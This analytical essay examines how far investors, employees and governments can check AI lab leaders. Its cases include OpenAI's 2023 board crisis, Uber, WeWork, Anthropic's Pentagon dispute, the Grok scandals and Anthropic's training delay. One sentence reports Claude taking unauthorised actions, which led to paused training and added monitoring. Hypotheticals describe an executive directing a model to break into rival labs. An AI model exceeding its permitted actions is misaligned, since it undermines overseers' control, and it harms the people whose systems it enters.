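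Thrive's influence was more direct because it was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and had not yet sent the money. According to press reports at the time, it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what Thrive did next. Employees who had expected to sell shares that winter had a financial reason to want him back, whatever they thought of the accusations against him.

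That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Dario Amodei in charge. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger would probably have needed Microsoft's approval.

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's office on Sunday to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. The directors refused to reinstate Altman. Murati texted him that the directors were convinced of their decision and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

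By Monday, employees were signing a letter threatening to resign unless the directors stepped down. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed, with Murati's name first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did it to save the company from destruction. Microsoft's shares rose about 2% to a record.

On Tuesday the two sides agreed on a new board of Taylor, D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and accepted an investigation into his conduct. Thrive's share purchase went ahead. In March 2024, the law firm investigating him concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish a full report.

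### Microsoft's offer to the staff

Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff, match their pay and replace the shares they would give up. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, puts the offer at up to $29 billion. That is between $32 million and $38 million for each of 770 people, although senior researchers would have received far more. Either figure is about twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI.

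Nadella said he made the offer to limit the damage to Microsoft. The company had diverted scarce chips from its own researchers to OpenAI and had come to rely on OpenAI for much of its AI technology. He told the court that this meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. If OpenAI's staff had left for Google or Musk's xAI, or founded a new company, Microsoft would have lost the people building its most important AI products. He testified that hiring them was not his preferred outcome, but that losing them to a competitor would have been the worst.

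Nadella also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. But McCauley said in her deposition that he seemed to want the old leadership back, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. Both accounts may be accurate, since Microsoft was preparing to hire OpenAI's entire staff and so did not need to demand anything.

Nadella had some reason to distrust the directors. He asked them for specifics and got no clear answers, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, and he came to think jealousy might have played a part. Microsoft customers who depended on OpenAI's models also wanted to know whether the service would continue. However, Microsoft prepared to support Altman before anyone had established whether the charges against him were true. Its lawyers had the new subsidiary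 ready little more than a day after the dismissal.

### Who chose the new directors

On 21 November, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about possible directors. Most of the names were at first hidden in the published court exhibits, but Nadella's testimony in May 2026 revealed many of them, as GeekWire reported. The table lists the clearest reactions to the candidates.

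| Candidate | Microsoft's reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google's cloud business | Scott: "strong, strong no"; Nadella also objected | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Belinda Johnson, former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great" | Did not join |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith considered him too risky | Joined in November 2023 |
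| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |

Microsoft therefore had influence over the choice but did not control it. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion. Summers joined despite Smith's doubts, which supports Nadella's account. The two candidates Nadella objected to did not join, but the messages do not prove that his objections were the reason. Musk's lawyers selected these exhibits to support their case, so other conversations might give a different impression.

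Microsoft's reasons for its choices are clearer. Nadella said he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough experience to keep OpenAI from falling apart.

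The arrangement was flawed as a form of oversight because Altman was consulting his largest investor about who should supervise him, and the new board would also investigate his dismissal. The directors who had dismissed him kept some influence, since D'Angelo stayed on the board and Altman had to give up his seat for a few months. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all left the board. The day after the deal, Meyer (2023) judged in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that it suited Microsoft very well. Microsoft soon gained an observer's seat on the board.

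### The outcome of Musk's lawsuit

Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and donor, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a profit-making business. He later accused Microsoft of helping them. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two claims against Microsoft but let the claim of aiding a breach of duty go to trial, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). She found considerable evidence that Microsoft might have had "actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

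The trial lasted three weeks. According to GeekWire, the jury considered claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and a claim against Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust. Its verdict was only advisory. Musk asked for Altman's removal from the board and up to $150 billion, which he wanted to go to charity. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted its verdict. The claim against Microsoft also failed, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* noted that Musk could still appeal.

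The case was decided on timing, so the verdict did not settle whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI abandon its charitable purpose, or whether an investor without a board seat may help a dismissed chief executive choose new directors. The January ruling gives backers some reason for caution, because a company that knowingly helps a lab's leaders do wrong may face a jury trial. But the claim depended on what Microsoft knew, which gives backers another reason to avoid learning about wrongdoing.

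### Which lever brought Altman back

One explanation of these events is that rich backers overrode a board that was trying to restrain an executive. Another is that the employees decided the outcome, and that the directors lost their support by refusing to explain themselves.

The order of events partly supports the second explanation. Investors had pressed for Altman's return since the start of the weekend, yet on Sunday the directors appointed Shear instead. They relented only after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft did not create this loyalty. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign.

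But Nadella announced his offer only hours before the letter became public, so their effects can't be separated by timing. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, and Scott publicly promised on Tuesday to match their pay. Without the offer, employees who resigned would have given up valuable shares and had to hope that a new company could find thousands of chips. The offer would have let them continue much the same work on the same cloud, since Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

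The offer also meant that the directors could achieve less by holding out. When executives warned them that the company would be destroyed, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission, according to Sutskever's deposition. A director who thought Altman should not control very powerful AI might well have preferred an empty OpenAI to one that he ran. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, Altman would still have his researchers and plenty of chips, and the nonprofit would no longer have authority over him. This probably helps explain why the three independent directors gave in, even though they could still outvote Sutskever.

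The directors made the staff's decision easier by publishing no examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty. Murati did not tell her own team that her complaints had contributed to the dismissal, and Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind". Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience. If the directors had set out their evidence on Friday with Murati's open support, the staff might have split, though many employees would still have wanted to sell their shares to Thrive.

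It seems that the employees made the decisive threat and Microsoft made it believable. If Nadella had backed the interim chief executive and refused to hire anyone who resigned, more employees would probably have stayed. If the staff had been indifferent to Altman, Microsoft could have hired him and a few friends, and OpenAI would have continued under somebody else.

Microsoft therefore did not need votes, and the public evidence does not show that it threatened to suspend OpenAI's computing service. Microsoft could also withhold money. Semafor reported on 18 November that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised that January, and that much of the funding was in cloud credits. The directors must have known this, so an unspoken threat may have influenced them. But the leverage Microsoft visibly used was its ability to hire OpenAI's staff.

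A backer could also use job offers against an executive. If engineers discovered that their chief executive was using a model to spy on officials, Microsoft or Google could offer them all jobs at the same pay, and the executive would lose the people the project needed. But this works only if the employees know about the misconduct and want to leave. In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees had seen little of the evidence against Altman and wanted to keep him.

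### Uber in 2017

Investors have also forced out founders, though not yet at a frontier lab. Travis Kalanick lost his job running the taxi-hailing company Uber after four months of scandals. On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment that the company had failed to deal with. Four days later Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber over stolen designs. In March the New York Times revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to avoid officials who were trying to catch its drivers breaking local rules.

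Kalanick took leave on 13 June. A week later, two partners of the venture firm Benchmark met him in Chicago and gave him a letter in which five investors demanded his resignation. He argued with them for hours and resigned that day.

The five investors had about 40% of Uber's votes, including Benchmark's 20% or so. Kalanick had 16% and allies among the other early shareholders, so the five could not be sure of winning a vote, but they could start a public fight that would damage Uber further. Uber did not urgently need their money. It had $7.2 billion in cash, enough to cover losses at the first quarter's rate of $708 million for about two and a half years. But Benchmark had good reason to fear for its own stake, which was about 13% of a company worth nearly $70 billion, or about $9 billion.

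Uber had broken or ignored taxi rules in many cities long before 2017. Investors may not have known about Greyball, but newspapers had covered Uber's fights with regulators. They kept investing while the company's valuation rose from about $18 billion in mid-2014 to more than $60 billion two years later. Investors turned against Kalanick when his conduct began to threaten the value of their shares.

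Uber's investors had also given up some of their power in 2016, while the company was doing well, by agreeing to let Kalanick fill three new board seats. He took one himself after resigning as chief executive, and in September 2017 he filled the other two without consulting the board. By then Benchmark had sued him, claiming he had obtained the seats by hiding misconduct. The dispute ended in January 2018, when SoftBank bought a large stake and Uber abolished its supervoting shares. It had taken four months to remove Kalanick as chief executive and seven more to end the rest of his special powers.

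### WeWork in 2019

Adam Neumann, a co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, could outvote all his investors combined because his shares carried 20 votes each. SoftBank, the largest outside investor, owned roughly 29% of the stock and had valued the company at $47 billion in January 2019.

WeWork published its prospectus on 14 August, disclosing huge losses and Neumann's private dealings with the company, such as renting it buildings he partly owned. By mid-September, advisers were discussing a valuation below $20 billion, and WeWork postponed the listing. SoftBank and several directors then pressed Neumann to step down. On 24 September, he voted with the rest of the board to replace himself. He also agreed to cut his votes to three per share.

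Neumann gave in because WeWork was running out of money. It had lost $1.9 billion in 2018 and planned to raise at least $3 billion by selling shares in a public listing. Banks had promised another $6 billion, but only if the listing succeeded. He could have used his votes to dismiss the directors, but then the company might have had nobody to pay its bills.

SoftBank had to rescue WeWork in October with $5 billion of new financing and an offer to buy up to $3 billion of existing shares. The deal allowed Neumann to sell up to $970 million of shares and receive a $185 million consulting fee. SoftBank later withdrew the share offer. Neumann sued and eventually settled. An investor that needs a founder's cooperation may have to pay for it, even when the founder has nearly ruined the company.

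The table compares the three cases.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Uber, 2017 | WeWork, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What investors wanted | The chief executive's return | His resignation | His resignation |
| Investors' votes | None for directors | About 40% for the five who signed the letter | A minority; Neumann had the majority |
| Need for outside money | High, and mostly from Microsoft | Low for about two years | Urgent |
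| Trigger | The board's decision to dismiss him | Public scandals | A failed stock market listing |
| Time | Five days | Four months from Fowler's account | Six weeks from the prospectus |

Neumann's case is the more encouraging one for backers of Anthropic, whose founders also control the general vote, because it shows that a shortage of money can force out a founder who holds supervoting shares. Anthropic has no such shortage at present, though OpenAI's finances look more like WeWork's.

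### Research on founder replacement

Three or four famous quarrels are little to generalise from, but economists have studied larger groups of young companies. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined 213 investments by venture capitalists in 119 companies. The contracts commonly gave investors more board seats or votes if the company did badly, and let founders keep or regain them if it did well. Such terms protect investors against a failing founder but give them the least control when the founder is succeeding.

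Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri (2002) studied about 170 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Companies with venture capital were more likely to replace a founder with an outside chief executive, and did so sooner. Some founders agreed to the change and others resisted it.

Noam Wasserman (2003) followed 202 internet start-ups to see when founders lost the job of chief executive. The risk rose after a company finished developing its first product and after it raised a new round of money. Success could therefore lead to a founder's removal, because a company with a product to sell needs different skills from one still inventing it, and each new round gives investors an opportunity to insist on a change.

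It is harder to find out whether replacing founders helps. Investors usually replace a founder when a company is in trouble, so companies that change leaders often do worse afterwards, even if the new leader is better. Michael Ewens and Matt Marx tried to solve this problem in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018). They combined records of US venture investments with hand-collected data on founders' departures. They then used changes in 14 states' laws between 1995 and 2016 on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival.

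Ewens and Marx reasoned that changes in non-compete laws affect how many experienced managers a start-up can hire from other companies. When a state starts enforcing non-compete agreements more strictly, outside managers become harder to hire and investors replace fewer founders, for reasons that have little to do with how well any one start-up is doing. A simple comparison linked replacement with worse results, but when Ewens and Marx looked only at the replacements explained by these legal changes, companies that replaced their founders did better. This method works only if the laws don't affect start-ups' results in other ways, which is debatable because they also affect how easily a start-up's own engineers can leave.

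This evidence suggests that investors can remove founders and sometimes improve a company by doing so. But the studies mostly cover small companies in which investors had votes and board seats. The studies also measured commercial success, and a founder may earn excellent returns for investors while abusing power.

What happened at OpenAI also fits Ewens and Marx's finding that outside managers are important. The directors reportedly offered the top job to Nat Friedman, who had run the software site GitHub, and to Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, and both declined. Amodei did not take it either. Very few people have run a frontier lab, and most of them already work for a competitor. A backer that wanted to remove a lab's chief executive would first have to find someone the researchers would follow.

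### When investors turn against a chief executive

At Uber and WeWork, investors acted after the chief executive's conduct had become public and begun to cost them money. Uber's investors had votes, and WeWork could not do without its investors' money. Both groups thought the company would be worth more under someone else. At OpenAI, investors thought replacing the chief executive would make the company less valuable, and they acted quickly against the people who had removed him.

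A profitable bid for dominance would meet almost none of these conditions while it was going well. Suppose a lab's chief executive orders an unreleased model to break into rival labs and copy their research. The lab's next product improves, its revenue rises and its shares gain 30%. The backers have no scandal to respond to and no losses to explain to their shareholders. The lab needs less of their money, and they would expect any successor to do worse. Uber's investors tolerated years of conflict with the law in much less favourable circumstances.

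If the plan leaked, customers might leave for fear that the lab was reading their data, prosecutors would investigate, and the other labs would sue. The backers would then have several of the motives that led Benchmark to act, and some would probably demand a resignation. They could press OpenAI's directors or, at Anthropic, the directors whom the trustees elect.

Even then, a leak might produce confusion like OpenAI's in 2023. The accused executive could deny everything and blame a jealous colleague. Employees who were about to sell their shares would have reason to believe the denial, and a cloud company would worry that the best researchers might go to a rival. Directors who want backers on their side therefore need evidence they can show outsiders on the first day and a successor who will publicly support the decision. They could also ask the main cloud partners in advance to promise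 not to hire a dismissed chief executive's team for a few weeks. Competition law limits agreements not to hire, so the directors would need legal advice. But a short delay would give employees time to read the evidence before choosing a side.

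## What backers did in the disputes of 2025 and 2026

Between mid-2025 and the end of 2026, backers of Anthropic and of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three public occasions to challenge a chief executive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the US military's terms, which put much of the company's business at risk. xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and later produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. Amodei also postponed training Anthropic's next model days after the company sold shares to the public.

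None of these disputes involved a bid for dominance. Backers could also read about all of them in the news, so the disputes show whether backers wanted to intervene and had the means, but reveal little about whether a backer would notice a secret project.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic supplied Claude for classified military work through Amazon's cloud, but Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted its AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the dispute to early December 2025 at the latest, when Amodei had a tense meeting with the department's technology chief, Emil Michael. Officials said the exceptions were unnecessary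 because both uses were already illegal.

In February 2026 the department gave Anthropic an ultimatum. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*, the department threatened to cancel the company's contracts and to label it a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to force Anthropic to remove Claude's safeguards. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. OpenAI signed its own classified contract that day, and Sam Altman said the contract ruled out the same two uses.

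The lost contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The label was far more dangerous, because it could force military contractors to stop using Claude. Business customers brought in about 80% of Anthropic's $19 billion in annualized revenue, so losing 1.3% of those sales would have cost as much as losing the contract. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised half of its $60 billion in venture funding the month before.

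Hegseth's announcement also threatened Anthropic's supply of chips. He wrote that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so the ban, taken literally, would have stopped them from renting computing power to Anthropic.

### How the backers responded

Amazon had good reason to defend Anthropic, the largest user of its Trainium chips. But Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to two people Albergotti cites.

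Other backers worked in private. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Jassy, and that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were in touch with Anthropic's executives and other investors about possible solutions. Some investors called their contacts in the administration. They mainly wanted to prevent a ban that would cover all military contractors. They told Anthropic's executives that they supported the company but hoped for a settlement. Some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonised officials he should have cultivated, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

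Amazon and Nvidia also belong to a trade group that wrote to Hegseth on 4 March expressing concern about the label. The letter did not name Anthropic, and the group's other members included OpenAI and Apple, so no company had to confront the government alone.

A few smaller investors spoke openly and disagreed with one another. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's two limits but was disappointed that it was airing a national security matter in public. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic overall, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not help. None of them had much influence. Some had invested only through special-purpose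 vehicles, which pool several people's money to buy shares, and one had already sold.

Microsoft gave the clearest public support. On 10 March it filed a brief backing Anthropic's request that a court suspend the label, despite its large military business. It also had a commercial motive, because it had built Claude into some of its products and would have had to change the versions it sold to the military. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also told customers that they would keep offering Claude for non-defence work. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was more detached, saying in late February that he hoped the two sides would agree but that it would not be the end of the world if they didn't.

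Amodei kept both limits and sued the government on 9 March. A federal judge in San Francisco suspended the label later that month, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related order. Amodei did apologise for the tone of a leaked memo in which he had criticised Altman and the administration. His investors had asked for this kind of diplomacy, but he was also still talking to the Pentagon and had his own reasons to be polite.

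Investors had little leverage over Amodei because Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and did not need more money soon. Some also accepted that he could not give in without alienating employees and the many customers who had come to Claude because of his stance. Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store that weekend. The staff's loyalties limited what investors could sensibly ask for, as they had at OpenAI in 2023.

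The dispute also shows that investors' pressure can work against safeguards. The investors who wanted a compromise were asking Amodei to be more flexible towards a government seeking fewer limits on its use of AI. If they had been able to dismiss him, they might have used that power to remove Claude's restrictions on surveillance.

### How much silence reveals

On 4 March Albergotti reported that Anthropic's prominent backers were conspicuously quiet, and Reuters reported the same day that several of them were active in private. Both reports were probably right, since investors can act without speaking publicly. One investor told Albergotti that speaking out might inflame the administration, and another said Anthropic had asked investors to say nothing.

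A small calculation shows how weak this kind of evidence is. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a backer is or is not pressing a lab in private. If 90% of backers who apply private pressure stay silent in public, and 95% of those who apply none do, then hearing nothing lowers the chance of private pressure only slightly:

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

Reports of private pressure have their own weaknesses. Most of the people who spoke to Reuters and Albergotti were anonymous, and an investor may talk to a journalist to claim credit or blame the chief executive. Mathews's six investors came from a group of more than 270 and were probably not typical of it. Better evidence can take years to appear. Microsoft's messages about OpenAI's board in 2023 became public only because Musk sued.

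It is easier to observe whether a backer kept paying and whether the executive changed course. For Grok, there is almost no other evidence.

### Grok's scandals and xAI's money

xAI built Grok into the social network X, which it had bought in March 2025. The table sets Grok's main scandals beside the company's fundraising.

| Date | Grok | xAI's money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | | xAI has raised $10 billion, half of it debt |
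| 8 July 2025 | Grok praises Hitler in posts on X | |
| 12 July 2025 | xAI apologises | The Wall Street Journal reports that SpaceX will invest $2 billion |
| 6 November 2025 | | Tesla's shareholders vote on investing in xAI |
| Late December 2025 | X users start making sexualised images of real people in large numbers | |
| 6 January 2026 | | xAI announces another $20 billion |
| 9 to 14 January 2026 | X restricts Grok's image tools in stages | |
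| 16 January 2026 | | Tesla agrees to invest about $2 billion |
| 2 February 2026 | | SpaceX buys xAI |

In the second scandal, users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

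The investors in the January round included Nvidia, Cisco, the fund manager Fidelity and state funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Together they put in $5 billion more than xAI had sought. None is known to have withdrawn, delayed its payment or asked for changes to Grok. Most had probably agreed to invest before the scandal became widely known, and might have had to break a contract to pull out. But the Hitler posts were six months old by then, so the investors already knew that xAI released products with weak safeguards.

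Tesla is a better test because it signed its agreement while the images were in newspapers around the world. But Musk runs Tesla, so it was not an independent backer. A short news item in The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* noted that more Tesla shareholders voted for an investment in xAI than against it in an advisory vote. Tesla invested even though about 43% of the votes cast, counting abstentions, were in favour.

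SpaceX, which Musk also controls, then bought xAI for $250 billion. xAI's reported value in the January round was about $230 billion, so investors who had joined that round made a paper profit of about 9% within a month, during the scandal. They received SpaceX shares in return, so any who wanted to sell in protest at Grok would now also have to sell a stake in SpaceX's rocket and satellite business.

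X did change Grok, but the timing suggests it was responding to governments more than to investors. On 9 January it limited image requests on X to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on the 14th. That day X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

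NBC News reported in April that Apple had privately threatened in January to remove Grok from its app store unless xAI improved its moderation. Apple was not an investor in xAI, but xAI needed the store to reach iPhone users. Apple's threat went unreported for months, so xAI's investors may also have complained in private. If they did, they still kept funding the company.

Musk has since reserved the right to take computing power back from Anthropic if its AI harms humanity. No investor is known to have put a similar condition on its funding of xAI. Musk controlled two of xAI's largest sources of funds and the buyer that rewarded its other investors, so an outside investor who objected could expect him to find the money elsewhere.

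### The delay to Anthropic's next model

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's stock began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

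Anthropic wanted to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. It was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work. Nolan (2026) added in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January.

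Shareholders who disliked the decision could have sold their shares, which had already had a difficult start. The shares fell 6% before trading opened on their second day (Reuters, *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026). On 24 November they dropped about 9% and traded below the $83 offer price (Moadel, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, 2026). But on the day of the announcement they opened about 7% higher. They closed up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

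A Korean news report by 김 (2026), *"AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등"···앤트로픽, 하루 새 시총 252조원 증가*, attributed the rise in Anthropic's shares, which left them 28.3% above the offer price, to the company's safety-first schedule. But Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributed the rise mainly to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used encryption. The shares had also gained about 11% on the previous trading day, before Amodei published anything about a delay.

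Tuesday's trading did not show how much investors valued the delay. By then Anthropic had published the research, which concerned possible weaknesses in newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Tangermann (2026) noted in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* that this was much less alarming than the rumours, yet the shares held their gains in early trading. If false hopes about encryption had caused the whole rise, some of it should have disappeared. But investors may have been responding to the real research as well as to the delay.

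Investors may already have known about the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes a passage in the prospectus saying that Anthropic had postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights. This could well be the same delay, since the length and purpose are similar. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue growth. Investors who read these passages before buying at $83 therefore accepted this kind of decision in advance.

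Shareholders also had little to lose immediately. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay affects only the next generation of models, and customers can still buy the current ones. Anthropic was so short of chips in 2026 that it could probably use some of the idle training capacity to serve customers. Shareholders would lose more later if a competitor used the six weeks to get ahead.

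None of Anthropic's large suppliers is known to have objected either. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft their minimum payments whether it trains a model in November or January. All three also sell competing models, and a delay gives them time to catch up. They would have much more reason to complain if Anthropic announced plans to buy fewer chips.

### What the founders' control contributed

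Amodei knew that the founders' voting control kept shareholders from removing him, which may have made it easier to announce the delay. But shareholders rarely vote on when a company starts a project, even where they elect the whole board, and a chief executive does not need protection from them when the company's share price has just risen 16%.

Earlier pauses also suggest that founder control was not essential. After Claude took unauthorised actions, Anthropic stopped training in some environments while it added monitoring, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported this on 1 September, before the listing and the voting structure that came with it. OpenAI paused training around the same time after problems with its own AI agents, although Altman has no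 comparable voting control there. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry thought an open letter had led to both pauses, and nobody in that account credited investors.

Anthropic was also under pressure from people with no financial stake in it. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a coalition had just declared that it was not a safe lab. Amodei may have had these critics or his own staff in mind when he decided what to announce.

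A harder test could come in January if a competitor releases a better model, Anthropic's shares fall to $60, and Amodei's security team asks for another two months. Investors would have a reason to demand that training start, and the founders' votes would let Amodei refuse. Those votes would protect him equally if he overruled the security team.

Amodei has also proposed a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Such a law would slow Anthropic's US competitors too, so shareholders would have less reason to fear that their company would lose its position by being cautious. It would also apply to executives who did not want to wait.

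### Pressure from the government and from employees

The US government and OpenAI's employees both got clearer results in 2026 than investors did. Anthropic's investors spent days in March asking for a softer tone. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July, according to an analysis Lawfare published in October.

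OpenAI's employees had no legal power over Greg Brockman, the company's president, but they also made him back down. He and his wife had promised $50 million, and paid half of it, to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group, or super PAC, that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that employees questioned OpenAI's policy chief about the group at a tense meeting in May. The company then said publicly, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, that it had never given money to a super PAC and that employees who did so spoke only for themselves.

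*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that by the start of October Brockman had told staff he had no plans to pay the second $25 million. Emarat Al Youm, an Emirati newspaper, attributed his retreat to fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, also funded the super PAC. In this dispute, employees changed Brockman's mind while an OpenAI investor was funding the same campaign.

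## Sovereign funds and host governments

MGX, an investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It is a sovereign investor, meaning a state owns or directs it. Besides profit, a state may want early access to technology, closer security ties with the United States, or influence over a company that its ministries use. Along with money, it can also offer land, electricity and permits to a lab, and later withdraw them.

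Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs Abu Dhabi's MGX. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that he also controls G42, the AI company leading the construction of a data centre for OpenAI, and that he is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother. If he lost confidence in an OpenAI executive, he could complain as a shareholder, a landlord and a security official.

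MGX also manages other people's money. In *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, Nagraj (2026) reported interest from institutional and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. These investors expect returns, which limits how much profit MGX's managers can give up to serve Emirati policy.

### What the funds own

The table lists the main known investments. The entries for MGX come from Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) and Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*; the others come from company announcements and press reports. Most funds do not disclose what they paid, so the sums are for whole funding rounds unless the entry gives the fund's own share. A dash means these sources list no investment.

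| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Co-led the $122 billion round of March 2026; joined the $11 billion raised by November | Co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026; joined the $65 billion round in May and the stock market listing | Joined the $20 billion round of January 2026 |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | — | Bought about $500 million of non-voting shares in 2024 | — |
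| Qatar Investment Authority | — | Joined rounds in 2025 and 2026 | Joined rounds in 2024 and 2026 |
| Saudi-linked companies | — | — | Humain put in $3 billion in 2026; Kingdom Holding joined a round in 2024 |
| GIC (Singapore) | — | Joined a round in 2025; co-led the round of February 2026 | — |
| Temasek (Singapore) | — | Joined the round of February 2026 | — |

Varghese reports that MGX told Bloomberg its Anthropic shares had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the close of their first trading day. Anthropic was then worth roughly $1.75 trillion, so MGX owned at least 1.1% of it. MGX would own 2% only if it had paid about $15 billion for its shares.

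None of these funds is known to have a board seat or a veto at a lab, although their purchase agreements are private and may give them information that other shareholders lack. At OpenAI and Anthropic, they could not elect a majority of the directors even if they combined their shares.

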